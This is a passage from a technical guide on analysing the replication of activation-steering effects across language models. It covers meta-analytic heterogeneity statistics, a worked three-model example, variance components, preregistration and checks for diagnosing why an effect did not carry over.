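If all the true effects were equal, $Q$ would follow a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom, which has a mean of $K-1$. A much larger $Q$ is evidence of heterogeneity. But $Q$ also grows with the number of settings and the number of prompts in each, so it doesn't measure how large the differences are.

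The excess of $Q$ over $K-1$ gives an estimate of $\tau^2$. The most common formula is DerSimonian and Laird's:

$$\hat\tau^2 = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{Q-(K-1)}{\sum w_k - \sum w_k^2 / \sum w_k}\right\}$$

The square root of the estimated variance of the true effects, $\hat\tau$, is in the same units as the effect. If the effect is in percentage points and $\hat\tau$ is 10, the true effects typically lie about 10 points from their mean.

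To estimate $\mu$, the researcher recalculates the mean with weights that include $\hat\tau^2$:

$$w_k^* = \frac{1}{s_k^2 + \hat\tau^2} \qquad \hat\mu = \frac{\sum w_k^* y_k}{\sum w_k^*} \qquad SE(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum w_k^*}}$$

When $\hat\tau$ is large, these weights are nearly equal. Ten thousand prompts in one model then count for little more than a hundred.

$I^2$ is the estimated percentage of the variation between results that comes from heterogeneity rather than sampling error:

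$$I^2 = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{Q-(K-1)}{Q}\right\} \times 100\%$$

None of these statistics directly answers the replicator's usual question, which is what to expect in the next model. The prediction interval does. The usual formula, which Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter proposed in 2009, is

$$\hat\mu \pm t_{K-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + SE(\hat\mu)^2}$$

where $t_{K-2}$ is the two-sided 5% t value for $K-2$ degrees of freedom. A confidence interval for $\mu$ shrinks towards zero width as the number of settings grows. A prediction interval shrinks only to about $\mu \pm 1.96\tau$, since the settings really do differ.

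Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, advise caution in interpreting prediction intervals. They find no convincing theoretical basis for the $K-2$ degrees of freedom, and with few studies the formula's coverage differs from the nominal 95%. Even a method that reaches 95% does so only on average over repeated use. With few studies, most intervals cover almost all of the true effects while others cover far fewer, and a reader can't tell which kind a given interval is.

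Meta-analyses in medicine also often have few studies to combine. *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* cites three summaries of the Cochrane Library, a collection of medical reviews, in which the median number of studies per meta-analysis was seven, six and three. Steering papers that test two or three models are at the bottom of that range.

### A high I² can go with a tiny spread

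Many researchers read $I^2$ as a measure of how much an effect varies, with anything above 50% or 75% counting as a lot. If every setting has about the same standard error $s$, then

$$I^2 \approx \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

Adding prompts reduces $s$ but does not change $\tau$, so $I^2$ rises towards 100% whenever $\tau$ is above zero. Suppose steering raises a behaviour by 40 points on average, with a $\tau$ of 1 point between models. With a standard error of 2 points in each model, $I^2$ is 20%. With enough prompts to cut the standard error to 0.2 points, $I^2$ rises to 96%. In both cases the true effect is between 38 and 42 points in nearly every model.

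Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, showed this by taking 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks and simulating them with more patients, while keeping the true heterogeneity fixed.

| Size of each trial | Estimated $\tau^2$ | $Q$ | $I^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.018 | 85 | 18.6% |
| 4 times | 0.008 | 98 | 29.2% |
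| 16 times | 0.027 | 454 | 84.8% |
| 64 times | 0.028 | 1,708 | 96.0% |

The estimates of $\tau^2$ fluctuate randomly. $I^2$ rises from negligible to extreme, although the drugs' effects differ no more between trials than before.

Many Labs 2 had the same problem with real data. Ten of its 28 effects had an $I^2$ of at least 50%, but only one had a $\tau$ above 0.2, the level Klein and colleagues describe as moderate. Steering researchers are especially likely to face this problem, because running ten times as many prompts is much cheaper than recruiting ten times as many patients. A replicator should report $\tau$ in the units of the outcome and say how large it would have to be to matter.

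### Joy steering in three models

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, provide a real example with usable error bars. They steered towards joy in three models that accept text, sound and images. For each model, they built a vector from the difference between joyful and neutral examples. They added it at four layers at once, matched across models by relative depth, and always scaled it to 12% of the length of the activations. Each model then answered 30 neutral prompts, and an emotion classifier estimated the probability that each answer expressed joy. The effect is the average change in that probability from the unsteered answers.

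The published 95% intervals come from bootstrapping, which means recalculating the effect many times on resampled data. The intervals are slightly lopsided, but if we treat the effect estimate as normally distributed, its standard error is the interval's width divided by 3.92. For Qwen2.5-Omni this gives (0.693 − 0.393)/3.92 = 0.0765.

| Model | Effect | 95% interval | $s_k$ | $w_k$ | Contribution to $Q$ |
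|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | 0.0765 | 170.7 | 16.3 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.415 | 0.289 to 0.536 | 0.0630 | 251.9 | 7.7 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.022 | −0.064 to 0.122 | 0.0474 | 444.2 | 21.1 |

The weights sum to 866.8 and the weighted mean is 0.240. None of the three intervals contains 0.240, so a single common effect fits these models badly. $Q$ is 45.1 with two degrees of freedom. If the models shared one effect, a value this large would occur by chance less than once in a billion times. $I^2$ is (45.1 − 2)/45.1, or 96%.

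The squared weights sum to about 289,900, and dividing by 866.8 gives 334.4. Therefore

$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{45.1 - 2}{866.8 - 334.4} = 0.081 \qquad \hat\tau = 0.28$$

The new weights are 11.5, 11.8 and 12.0, so the three models now count almost equally. They give a mean of 0.325 with a standard error of 0.168. With three models, $t_{K-2}$ has one degree of freedom and equals 12.71, so the prediction interval is

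$$0.325 \pm 12.71\sqrt{0.081 + 0.168^2} = 0.325 \pm 4.20$$

or −3.88 to 4.53. A probability can't change by more than 1 in either direction, so the interval includes every possible result for a fourth model.

Mátrai and colleagues note that one popular package uses the normal distribution by default. Here that replaces 12.71 with 1.96 and gives an interval of −0.32 to 0.97, which looks more useful but treats $\tau$ as known. The 95% interval for $\tau$, based on which values are compatible with $Q$, runs from 0.13 to 1.7, so the data show that the models differ but leave how much they differ very uncertain.

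Testing more models would narrow the prediction interval, but it would still include zero, because an effect that varies this much between models would be absent in some of them. With the same mean and $\hat\tau$, the interval would be about −0.4 to 1.0 for ten models and about −0.2 to 0.9 for an unlimited number.

Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, suggest also reporting the expected share of comparable studies that would show benefit or harm. For joy steering, assuming a normal distribution with mean 0.325 and standard deviation 0.285, 79% of models would have an effect above 0.1 and 13% would have an effect below zero. These percentages are easier to understand than an interval from −3.88 to 4.53, but with three models they are little more than a guess, because they depend on the same poor estimate of $\tau$.

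Wang and colleagues describe MiniCPM as a boundary case rather than a simple failure to replicate, because a formula for predicting its best layer also failed and the geometry of its emotion directions was unstable. They may be right, but leaving MiniCPM out greatly changes the estimates. For Qwen and Phi-4 alone, the mean is 0.47, $\hat\tau$ is 0.06 and $Q$ is 1.8, which is unremarkable for two models. A claim about models in general has to include the one where steering didn't work, at least until someone can identify such models before steering them.

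They also attribute the weaker effect in Phi-4 to its smaller size. A $Q$ of 1.8 with one degree of freedom has a p-value of 0.18, so the effect may not differ between the two models. Even if it does, the models also differ in design and training, so comparing them can't show that size is the cause.

The evidence is similarly weak for their conclusion that the best layer for steering lies in the same narrow band in every model. The best layers were 48%, 54% and 74% of the way through the three models. Layers picked at random, one from each model, would fall within a band that narrow about one time in six.

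The choice of judge matters about as much as the choice of model here. When Wang and colleagues scored Qwen on 150 prompts with GPT-5.5 instead of the classifier, the effect was 0.246, with an interval of 0.211 to 0.283. That is 0.30 lower than with the classifier, a difference slightly larger than $\hat\tau$. The two judges mostly agreed on which answers were more joyful (their scores had a rank correlation of 0.81), but not on how much steering changed them. Anyone who combined GPT-5.5 scores for one model with classifier scores for another could easily mistake a difference between judges for a difference between models.

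### Prompts, models and seeds together

The three-model calculation also can't separate differences between models from variation in the extracted vectors. Wang and colleagues used a fixed set of examples for extraction, so a vector that happened to work unusually well or badly would look like a property of the model. The published intervals don't cover this variation, and $\hat\tau$ includes it. The formulas above also treat the models' sampling errors as independent, but the models probably answered the same prompts, so those errors may be correlated.

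A crossed design solves both problems. The researcher tests every model on the same prompts, with several vectors each, and every vector comes from a different random draw of examples. Let $y_{mps}$ be the effect in model $m$ on prompt $p$ with draw $s$. A mixed model splits it into parts:

$$y_{mps} = \mu + a_m + b_p + c_s + (ab)_{mp} + (ac)_{ms} + (bc)_{ps} + e_{mps}$$

Each part has a mean of zero and its own variance, called a variance component. Klein and colleagues fitted a simpler model of this kind in Many Labs 2, with two crossed factors, effects and samples.

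| Component | What a large value means |
|---|---|
| Model, $\sigma^2_M$ | Steering works better in some models than in others, whatever the prompt |
| Prompt, $\sigma^2_P$ | Some prompts are easy to steer in every model |
| Seed, $\sigma^2_S$ | Some draws of examples give a better vector in every model |
| Model by prompt, $\sigma^2_{MP}$ | The prompts that steer well in one model steer badly in another |
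| Model by seed, $\sigma^2_{MS}$ | A draw that suits one model doesn't suit another |
| Prompt by seed, $\sigma^2_{PS}$ | Vectors from different draws work on different prompts |
| Remainder, $\sigma^2_E$ | The answers vary from run to run, or all three factors interact |

The remedy depends on which component is large. If the seed component is large, using more examples per vector should help. If the model-by-prompt component is large, prompts known to work in one model are of little use in another. The researcher still needs the histogram, because the same variance could come from mild differences among all prompts or from a minority of anti-steerable ones.

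In R, the lme4 package fits this mixed-effects model with the formula `effect ~ 1 + (1|model) + (1|prompt) + (1|seed) + (1|model:prompt) + (1|model:seed) + (1|prompt:seed)`. If several models come from one family, the researcher should add a term for the family.

With $M$ models, $P$ prompts and $S$ draws, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_M}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_P}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_S}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{MP}}{MP} + \frac{\sigma^2_{MS}}{MS} + \frac{\sigma^2_{PS}}{PS} + \frac{\sigma^2_E}{MPS}$$

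Adding prompts reduces only the terms with $P$ in the denominator. Even with unlimited prompts, $\sigma^2_M/M$ and the terms for the draws remain in full. If the effect has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across models and a study tests two of them, the standard error of the average can't fall below $15/\sqrt{2}$, or 10.6 points, however many prompts the study uses.

### Dividing a fixed budget

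In an invented example, a team has enough compute for 12,000 runs, each measuring the effect once, for one prompt with one vector in one model. Preparing each new model and searching for its layer and strength takes as much compute as 500 runs. The team draws five sets of examples, and calculating the vectors takes almost no compute. A pilot study gives estimated standard deviations of 15 points for models, 10 for prompts, 4 for seeds, 12 for model by prompt, 5 for model by seed, 3 for prompt by seed and 40 for the remainder.

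Preparing two models takes 1,000 runs, which leaves 5,500 runs for each model, enough for 1,100 prompts with five vectors. The same calculation gives the other rows. The last three columns are in percentage points.

| Models | Prompts | Standard error of the overall average | Standard error of the effect in one model | Prediction interval for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,100 | 10.9 | 3.0 | Cannot be computed |
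| 6 | 300 | 6.5 | 3.2 | ± 45 |
| 12 | 100 | 4.9 | 3.7 | ± 35 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.6 | 6.0 | ± 33 |
| 23 | 4 | 6.6 | 12.2 | ± 34 |

Most of the first design's budget goes to prompts that add little precision to the overall estimate. Even with unlimited prompts in the same two models, the standard error would still be 10.9. The design also has no prediction interval, because the formula needs at least three models.

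Using 20 models gives the smallest standard error for the overall average, but an imprecise result for each model. Using 12 is nearly as good for the average and much better for each model, so 12 is probably the best choice here. With 23 models, preparation takes up almost the whole budget and leaves only four prompts, which is too few for either estimate.

The best division depends on the pilot's numbers. If models differed by only 3 points, prompts would matter more, and if preparing each model used up 3,000 runs of the budget, the team could test at most three models. A team without a pilot can run the calculation with a low and a high guess for $\sigma_M$ and choose a design that does tolerably well under both.

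A common mistake is to treat every run as independent. The two-model design has 11,000 runs with a total standard deviation of 46 points, so this mistake gives a standard error of $46/\sqrt{11{,}000}$, or 0.44 points. The correct standard error for a claim about models in general is 10.9 points, about 25 times as large.

### Models are not a random sample

All of these formulas treat the tested settings as independent draws from one distribution. But researchers choose language models that have public weights, fit on their hardware and work with existing code, rather than drawing them at random, and many of those models are related. It's also unclear what population the models should represent. It could be every model that exists today, the ones people use most, or the ones developers will release next year. Next year's models are often the most important population, and researchers can't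 sample from them at random.

Many Labs has this weakness too. The teams were volunteers, most of them at universities, and the organisers picked effects whose studies were short and simple enough to run in a web browser. Klein and colleagues accept that this limits their conclusions. But a participant pool in Poland probably changed little between 2014 and 2018, whereas we can infer less about a reasoning model from 2026 from a typical chat model from 2023.

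The objection is correct, so a prediction interval is not a guarantee about an arbitrary new model. But $Q$ still tests whether the tested models differ by more than the noise in their measurements, which requires no population of models, and $\hat\tau$ still describes how far apart those models are. For joy steering, both statistics remain valid for Qwen, Phi-4 and MiniCPM even if no other model resembles them.

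A prediction interval also makes sense for a new model if the researcher has no reason to expect it to differ from the tested ones. A researcher who has tested twelve chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters from different developers can reasonably use the interval for a thirteenth of the same sort. The interval may be far too narrow for a model a hundred times as large, or for one trained to reason at length. Researchers who want to cover such models need to test some of them.

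Models chosen for convenience tend to resemble one another, so the spread among them probably understates the spread among all models. Failures to replicate across these models are therefore more reliable evidence than successes. If an effect disappears in some of twelve similar models, testing a broader selection is unlikely to show that it is universal. But even if it appears in all twelve, a different kind of model might still lack it.

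A headline should omit the pooled mean when a study covers fewer than about five models, because $\hat\tau$ is then too uncertain to support a prediction. It should also omit the mean when the effects form separate groups, such as chat models that respond and reasoning models that don't, because the mean then describes neither group. The same applies when the reader is a developer who wants to steer one particular model and needs only the estimate for that model.

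The joy study meets the first of these conditions and possibly the second. Its results are best reported separately for each model. With this recipe and this classifier, steering raised the probability of joy by 55 points in Qwen2.5-Omni, 42 in Phi-4-Multimodal and 2 in MiniCPM-o, where the interval includes zero and excludes increases above about 12 points. These separate results are more useful than a mean of 32 points to a reader who wants to steer a fourth model.

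## Fixing the analysis before seeing the results

The intervals and variances in the last section are valid only if the researcher decided what to calculate before seeing the results. Someone who tries many versions of an experiment and reports the best one will usually find an effect even when there is none. Trying many versions is easy with steering, because a new vector can take seconds to compute and each test needs little computing power.

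### The choices a steering study leaves open

| Choice | Options a researcher could defend |
|---|---|
| Layer | Any of the model's 32 layers, or several at once |
| Strength | Seven or more values, fixed or scaled to the activations |
| Extraction | Difference of means, a trained vector, an autoencoder feature, a single pair of prompts |
| Token position | The last token, every token after the prompt, every token |
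| Prompts | Source of the questions, their number, their wording, the system prompt |
| Model | Which models to test, and which of them to mention |
| Judge | Answer letters, a classifier, one of several judge models, the wording of the rubric |
| Exclusions | Drop, retry or count as failures any refusals, incoherent replies and replies that the script can't read |

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists about thirty such choices for experiments on language models. Many are not visible in the finished paper. A reader can see that a study used Llama, but not that the same test failed in Qwen, or that the researcher reran unreadable replies until they came out well.

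### The best of 896 configurations

Suppose a researcher tries 32 layers, 7 strengths and 4 extraction methods, which makes 896 configurations, and none of them has any effect. Each measured effect is then noise around zero. At the usual threshold, about 22 configurations will look significantly positive and another 22 significantly negative. If the results are independent and normally distributed, the best of $N$ will on average lie about

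$$\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N - 0.375}{N + 0.25}\right)$$

standard errors above zero, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For 896 configurations this is 3.2. A paper that reported only the best one would give a p-value of about 0.001.

A useless vector moves the answer in the intended direction on about half of all questions. With 50 questions, the success rate has a standard error of 7.1 percentage points, so the best of 896 useless configurations would succeed on about 73% of them. To limit the risk of a false alarm across all 896 to 5%, a researcher would have to ignore any success rate less than 3.9 standard errors above 50%.

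Adding three token positions, five wordings, two judges and two exclusion rules raises the number of configurations to 53,760, but the average best result rises only from 3.2 to 4.2. Most of the inflation in the best result comes from the first few dozen configurations tried, so a small search isn't much safer than a large one.

Real configurations are less independent than this because they share questions and neighbouring layers often give similar vectors. When the steering strength is small, the effect is also roughly proportional to it, so the effect divided by its standard error is nearly the same at all seven strengths.

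| What varies independently | Configurations that count | Average best result, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, strengths and extraction methods | 896 | 3.2 |
| Layers and extraction methods | 128 | 2.6 |
| Blocks of four layers, and extraction methods | 32 | 2.1 |

Even in the last row, the average best result exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96. Correlation also means that if the 50 questions happen to favour the behaviour, hundreds of configurations will look good together. An effect that appears at twenty neighbouring layers is therefore much weaker evidence than twenty separate successes.

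Testing on a held-out set removes the inflation. The researcher picks the best configuration on one set of questions, then tests it once on questions not used to choose it. Any luck that helped it on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the expected success rate in the example falls from 73% back to 50%, and the ordinary p-value is valid again. Tan and colleagues chose their layers this way.

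A held-out set works only once, because a researcher who dislikes the result, changes the judge and tries again has made the set part of the search. If steering has no effect, the best of ten independent attempts will still average 1.5 standard errors above zero. Testing on new questions also can't show that the researcher picked the one model out of six in which steering worked.

### Preregistration, registered reports and multiverse analysis

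Preregistration means publicly recording the hypothesis, the analysis and the criteria for success before seeing the data. It shows which choices the researcher made in advance, so readers can separate confirmatory results, which test a prediction, from exploratory ones, which suggest a prediction to test later. It doesn't reduce the number of possible choices. Clinical researchers have registered trials for decades, and the US registry, which opened in 2000, now holds over half a million studies.

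A registered report goes further than preregistration because the journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and agrees to publish the paper whatever the result, provided they follow the plan. With preregistration alone, a null result can still go unpublished because journals and authors prefer positive results.

In a multiverse analysis, the researcher runs every defensible version of the analysis, instead of fixing one, and reports all the results. In his study of steering in agents, Pinto calculated the difference between the chat and agent midpoints in 56 ways. For every model and task that passed his checks, at least 52 of the 56 versions agreed on the sign of the difference, but its size varied by up to a factor of three depending on the type of curve he fitted. The sign is therefore much better established than the size. In the OLMo test, which he had excluded, only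 a quarter of the versions agreed on a sign.

Vaccaro ran a larger multiverse analysis on anchoring, the pull of an estimate towards a number the person or model has just seen. She tested 2,430 versions, combining nine models with different system prompts, anchors, questions and rules for outliers. The models' scores on her anchoring index ranged from below zero to above 1, while people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. A researcher could therefore have picked versions to support almost any conclusion.

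That range overstates how much freedom a careful researcher has, since she would average over the five questions instead of reporting one. Of the six things varied, only the outlier rule is a choice about how to analyse the same data. Changing any of the others produces a different experiment, so much of the resulting spread may be real variation in the effect. How a steering researcher should respond to a wide spread depends on its source. If it comes from exclusion rules, the result is fragile, but if it comes from differences between models, the effect may be solid in some models and absent in others.

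### What other sciences learned

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published its attempts to replicate 100 studies from three leading journals. Vaccaro recounts that 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and their effects were about half as large as the originals. Because a replication can miss a real effect, the 36% is not the share of findings that were true. But we would expect smaller effects in the replications if researchers and journals had selected the original results for being large.

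A later project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. It confirmed 55% of the claims and 49% of the papers. Small replication samples can't easily explain the failures, because the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

Incomplete protocols are a further problem that steering shares with cancer biology. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) describes an eight-year attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential cancer papers. None of the experiments came with a protocol complete enough to follow, and the team managed to repeat only 50. In those, the effects were on average 85% smaller than in the original papers.

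These projects show that the problem exists, but not that preregistration solves it. The most encouraging direct evidence that it does came from *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023), which *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted in 2024. The retraction followed a critique by Bak-Coleman and Devezer and an investigation of more than seven months, according to a statistics blog post, *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (Jessica, 2024). The retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), cites "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim", although the paper had said otherwise. According to the notice, the authors also already knew the data when they chose outcomes and analyses.

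The retraction removes some favourable evidence but doesn't show that preregistration fails. The laboratories had also used large samples, so the paper couldn't have shown which practice helped even if it hadn't been retracted. Vaccaro cites studies finding that preregistered work reports smaller effects and more null results than other work. This is consistent with preregistration limiting selection, but researchers who preregister may also differ in other ways from those who don't.

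The case for fixing the analysis of a steering study before seeing the results rests mainly on the arithmetic of 896 configurations. That arithmetic doesn't depend on what happened in psychology, so steering researchers don't need to wait for psychologists to settle this.

### Registered predictions in machine learning

In 2025 Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams found that AI conferences and journals did not require preregistration. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021, but they drew few submissions. In a proposal published at another large conference in 2026, Vaccaro asks conferences, journals and funders to make preregistration standard. Researchers would use her template to record exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, the judge's version and instructions, the rules for refusals, and how many prompts and models they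 had already tried.

Some researchers already work this way, including on steering. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied cases in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign in an otherwise correct calculation. They used 1,000 cases from five models to choose the layers, the direction and the criteria for success. They recorded these choices in git, which keeps a history of changes to files, and then ran the tests on 2,253 new cases. Of 29 registered checks, 23 passed, and the paper reports the six that failed.

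Removing the direction changed the wrong sign in 13 of 14 new integration errors in Llama 3.3 70B, but in only 3 of 68 in Phi-4. Across the nine combinations of model and task with results from both batches, the average success rate was 39% in the first batch and 40% in the second. Agarwal and colleagues had chosen the layers by how much each contributed to the sign. Choosing the layers where steering worked best would have made the success rate drop in the second batch.

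The new cases did reveal a side effect. On determinants, the same intervention in Gemma 3 27B spoiled 4 of 33 correct minus signs in the first batch and 70 of 93 in the second. Agarwal and colleagues explain that they had selected the first batch of correct answers to help find the layers, so it was not a random sample. Measuring side effects only on that batch would have made the intervention look far safer than it was.

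In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained small models that learned to follow a girl's name with "she" and then lost the rule later in the same training run. They reported the outcomes of all 42 predictions they had registered. Of these, 22 passed, 12 failed (one missed its threshold by 0.008) and 8 couldn't be scored because a measurement or an experiment hadn't met conditions set in advance.

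Researchers could use an "unscoreable" category to hide failures, so it matters whether the results they exclude would have supported their prediction. In one experiment, the models lost the rule as predicted, but the change to the training data had also damaged unrelated abilities. Li and Sreedhar discarded that favourable result, as their rules required.

They experimented with seeds 42 to 44 and trained further models with seeds 1042 to 1044, which they had not evaluated, inspected or plotted when they published. They also banned adding seeds after seeing a verdict. Nobody can have tuned the analysis to the untouched models, though these are not evidence yet. A steering researcher could similarly draw ten sets of extraction examples, develop the method on five and leave the other five unopened until the final test.

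Registering an analysis in advance can't show whether a real effect is limited to one dataset. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) registered 12,096 tests and ran half of them. The tests covered four Mamba models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token. On Wikipedia articles, one intervention on components that respond to line breaks seemed to have opposite effects in different models. The loss, which measures prediction error, changed by +0.58, −0.05, −0.15 and −0.58 in the four models. On a more varied collection of texts, the changes were +0.003, −0.002, +0.03 and +0.04. Jiang and Zhang reclassified this finding and two others as specific to the Wikipedia dataset.

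Four numbers in perfect order are weak evidence here, because the half of the grid that was run contains 504 such sets of four, and about 42 of them would be in rising or falling order by chance. The Wikipedia effect may still be real. Jiang and Zhang suggest that Wikipedia uses line breaks more regularly than code or poetry does. Whether or not the effect is real, its limit was found only by testing a second dataset.

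Pinto's registered prediction failed on a new model. His measure had ranked the models tested so far in exactly the order of their shifts between chat and agent use, first with four models and then with five. He used it to predict that Gemma 3 12B would need a higher steering strength as an agent than in chat, but it needed a lower one. Without the registered prediction, he could have adjusted the measure to fit Gemma and reported another perfect ranking.

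He also checked whether his code could report every outcome that his plans allowed for. In one finished study, he found two rules for which no code could produce either verdict. A researcher can catch this before registering by running the analysis on invented data in which the claim is false and checking that it reports a failure. Li and Sreedhar similarly wrote a second scoring program from the text of the plan and required it to agree with the first on artificial data before they read any real results for that experiment.

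A good plan is of little use if the paper drops parts of it without saying so. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) addresses this by listing in a table every registered item it changed, qualified or left out, with labels such as "not reported".

### A filled-in plan for one steering claim

The plan below registers the sycophancy claim used earlier as an example of a testable claim. The details are invented.

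| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The vector makes Llama 3.1 8B Instruct abandon correct answers less often when a user objects. The claim covers this model only. |
| Model | Named checkpoint and its hash, 16-bit weights, the developer's chat template, no system prompt, most probable token at each step |
| Vector | Difference of means over 300 pairs, drawn with seed 1 from a named file |
| Steering | Layer 14, strength −1, every token from the objection onwards |
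| Tried so far | Eight layers and three strengths on 200 pilot questions, three wordings of the objection, and Qwen2.5 7B, where the effect was 4 points |
| Test questions | From a named public set, without the pilot and extraction questions: 500 that the unsteered model answers correctly and 2,000 that it answers wrongly. A public random number, released a week after registration, sets the seed for the draw. |
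| Wording | Five objections, each used for a fifth of the questions |
| Outcome | Whether the last line of the reply matches the answer key |
| Exclusions | None. A reply without a readable answer counts as wrong. |
| Comparisons | No steering, strength −0.5, ten random vectors and nine vectors from unrelated contrasts, all of the same length |
| Success | Abandoned answers fall by at least 10 points compared with no steering, and by at least 5 compared with the best control. They fall at each step from strength 0 to −0.5 to −1. The model accepts correct objections at most 3 points less often. At least 99% of replies have a readable answer, and their average length changes by less than 10%. |
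| No verdict | The unsteered model abandons fewer than 20% of its correct answers, which leaves too little room for a fall |
| Reported in any case | Results for each wording, a histogram over questions, and the effects of five more vectors from new draws of examples |
| Changes | Dated notes, with reasons. Any analysis not listed here counts as exploratory. |

The entry for earlier attempts matters most to a sceptical reader. It shows that the researcher chose layer 14 from 24 combinations and limited the claim to one model because the effect was weak in Qwen.

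A researcher should also check that a true claim would probably pass. Suppose steering changes the outcome, in either direction, on 30% of questions. With 500 questions, the measured fall has a standard error of about 2.4 points. It would then exceed the 10-point threshold 98% of the time if the true fall were 15 points, but only half the time if the true fall were exactly 10.

Testing the limit on side effects requires more questions. With 500 questions, a harmless vector would exceed the 3-point limit by chance about one time in nine, compared with less than one time in a hundred with 2,000. Each added condition is another way for a true claim to fail, so researchers should do this calculation before registration, while they can still change the numbers.

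### Objections to registering

Registration restricts only what a researcher calls a test, so it leaves room for exploration, which is how most steering methods began. Many researchers worry that it would stifle this exploration. Turner and colleagues could not have learned from a registered plan which pairs of words to try, but they could have explored as they did and then registered one prediction about new prompts.

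Some studies don't need an unselected setting. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses settings chosen for their strong effect, and states that the experiment therefore tests how steering works when it is effective, not how often it succeeds. This selection is legitimate because the paper doesn't present the settings as typical.

A plan can also commit a researcher to a poor choice. Pinto registered one type of curve, which fit best in only one of five cases. Researchers usually deal with this by recording changes to the plan with their dates. Vaccaro also suggests rules that allow for surprises, such as switching to harder questions if the model gets more than 90% of the first set right.

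The most serious objection to registration is that runs are cheap enough to repeat in secret. A researcher can try all 896 configurations on the test questions, register the best one and then report its success as a confirmed prediction. Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that registration achieves much when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap runs make registration more necessary because they make undisclosed searches more likely, and that asking for the history of earlier attempts at least forces a dishonest researcher to lie on the record. She is right, but this offers little protection against someone willing to lie. A private git history is also weak protection, because its owner can rewrite the dates.

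The safer approach is to make secret testing before registration useless. If a public random number determines the 500 test questions after registration, nobody can tune a vector to those questions in advance. A researcher could still secretly test configurations on the whole pool of, say, 20,000 questions, but one that does well across the pool probably does work on questions of that kind. It is even harder to rig a prediction about a model that hasn't been released yet. Another team can also hold the test questions and run the final test.

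Machine learning researchers often say that rerunning an experiment is easier than registering it, because anyone can download the code and check the result, which psychologists can't do with people. Vaccaro answers that shared code reproduces only the published analysis and doesn't reveal the ones the researchers abandoned. Rerunning the code also wouldn't have exposed the scoring error in DoLa.

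The objection is right that an independent test on new questions and new models is better evidence than a registered study by the original team. Registering the first study matters less when someone is certain to run such a test, but often nobody does, and outsiders can't when the model is proprietary.

Replicators' choices can also bias the result towards success or failure. For example, a sceptic can make a replication fail by using the original layer number in a deeper model, or by testing only behaviours that steering rarely changes. Before the first run, replicators should therefore register the settings, the search budget and the result that would count as a failure, and ideally get the original authors to agree to them.

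## Finding out why an effect did not carry over

Suppose a steering vector raises a behaviour by 30 percentage points in the original model. A replicator follows a registered plan in a new model and measures 2 points, with a 95% interval that excludes anything above 8. A bug, a badly chosen layer or a real difference between the models could explain the smaller effect. The checks below start with those that take the least work.

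| Possible cause | Check | What points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the code or template | Run the new code on the original model | The effect is missing there too, or the unsteered scores look wrong |
| Wrong layer or strength | Sweep both, then retest the best setting on new questions | The effect appears at another setting |
| Poor extraction examples | Rebuild the vector from more pairs, then from better ones | The rebuilt vector works at the same layer and strength |
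| No single direction for the concept | Build separate vectors for groups of similar examples | Each vector works on its own group, but none works on all of them |
| Original effect not specific | Run control directions in the original model | The controls do as much as the published vector |

The check for specificity needs only the original model, so it should come second if the original paper reported no controls. All five checks assume the replication measures the same outcome as the original study. A vector that changes questionnaire answers about risk may have no effect on a gambling task, as Kocielnik and colleagues found.

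### Errors in the code or the template

If the new code also gives 2 points on the original model, the problem is in the code or in a setting that the original paper left out. If it gives 30, the code works for that model but may still fail on the next one. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) describes such a case. Mistral's tokenizer turns "France" or "cold" into one token but a digit into two, a space marker and the digit. Billa's code therefore had to look for the last token of the answer instead of the first, which for a digit is only the space marker. With this fix, Mistral got 64.5% of the arithmetic questions right.

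An error of this kind also distorts the unsteered scores and often affects only one type of answer. Steering at the wrong layer would not do this. Two other tests take only minutes. The first is to steer a hundred times too strongly, which should wreck the output. If the text doesn't change, the code isn't changing the activations. The second is to print the prompt token by token and mark where the code reads or adds the vector, which exposes most template errors.

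### The wrong layer or strength

Sweeping every layer is slow, and Billa offers a cheaper guide called the logit lens. Like DoLa, it applies the model's final step to an earlier layer. Its accuracy at layer $\ell$ is the share of $N$ prompts for which the most probable token there is already the correct answer $t_i$:

$$A(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{top token at layer } \ell \text{ for prompt } i = t_i\right]$$

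Billa also trains a small network at each layer to correct the activations before the final step. Comparing the two accuracies gives a prediction:
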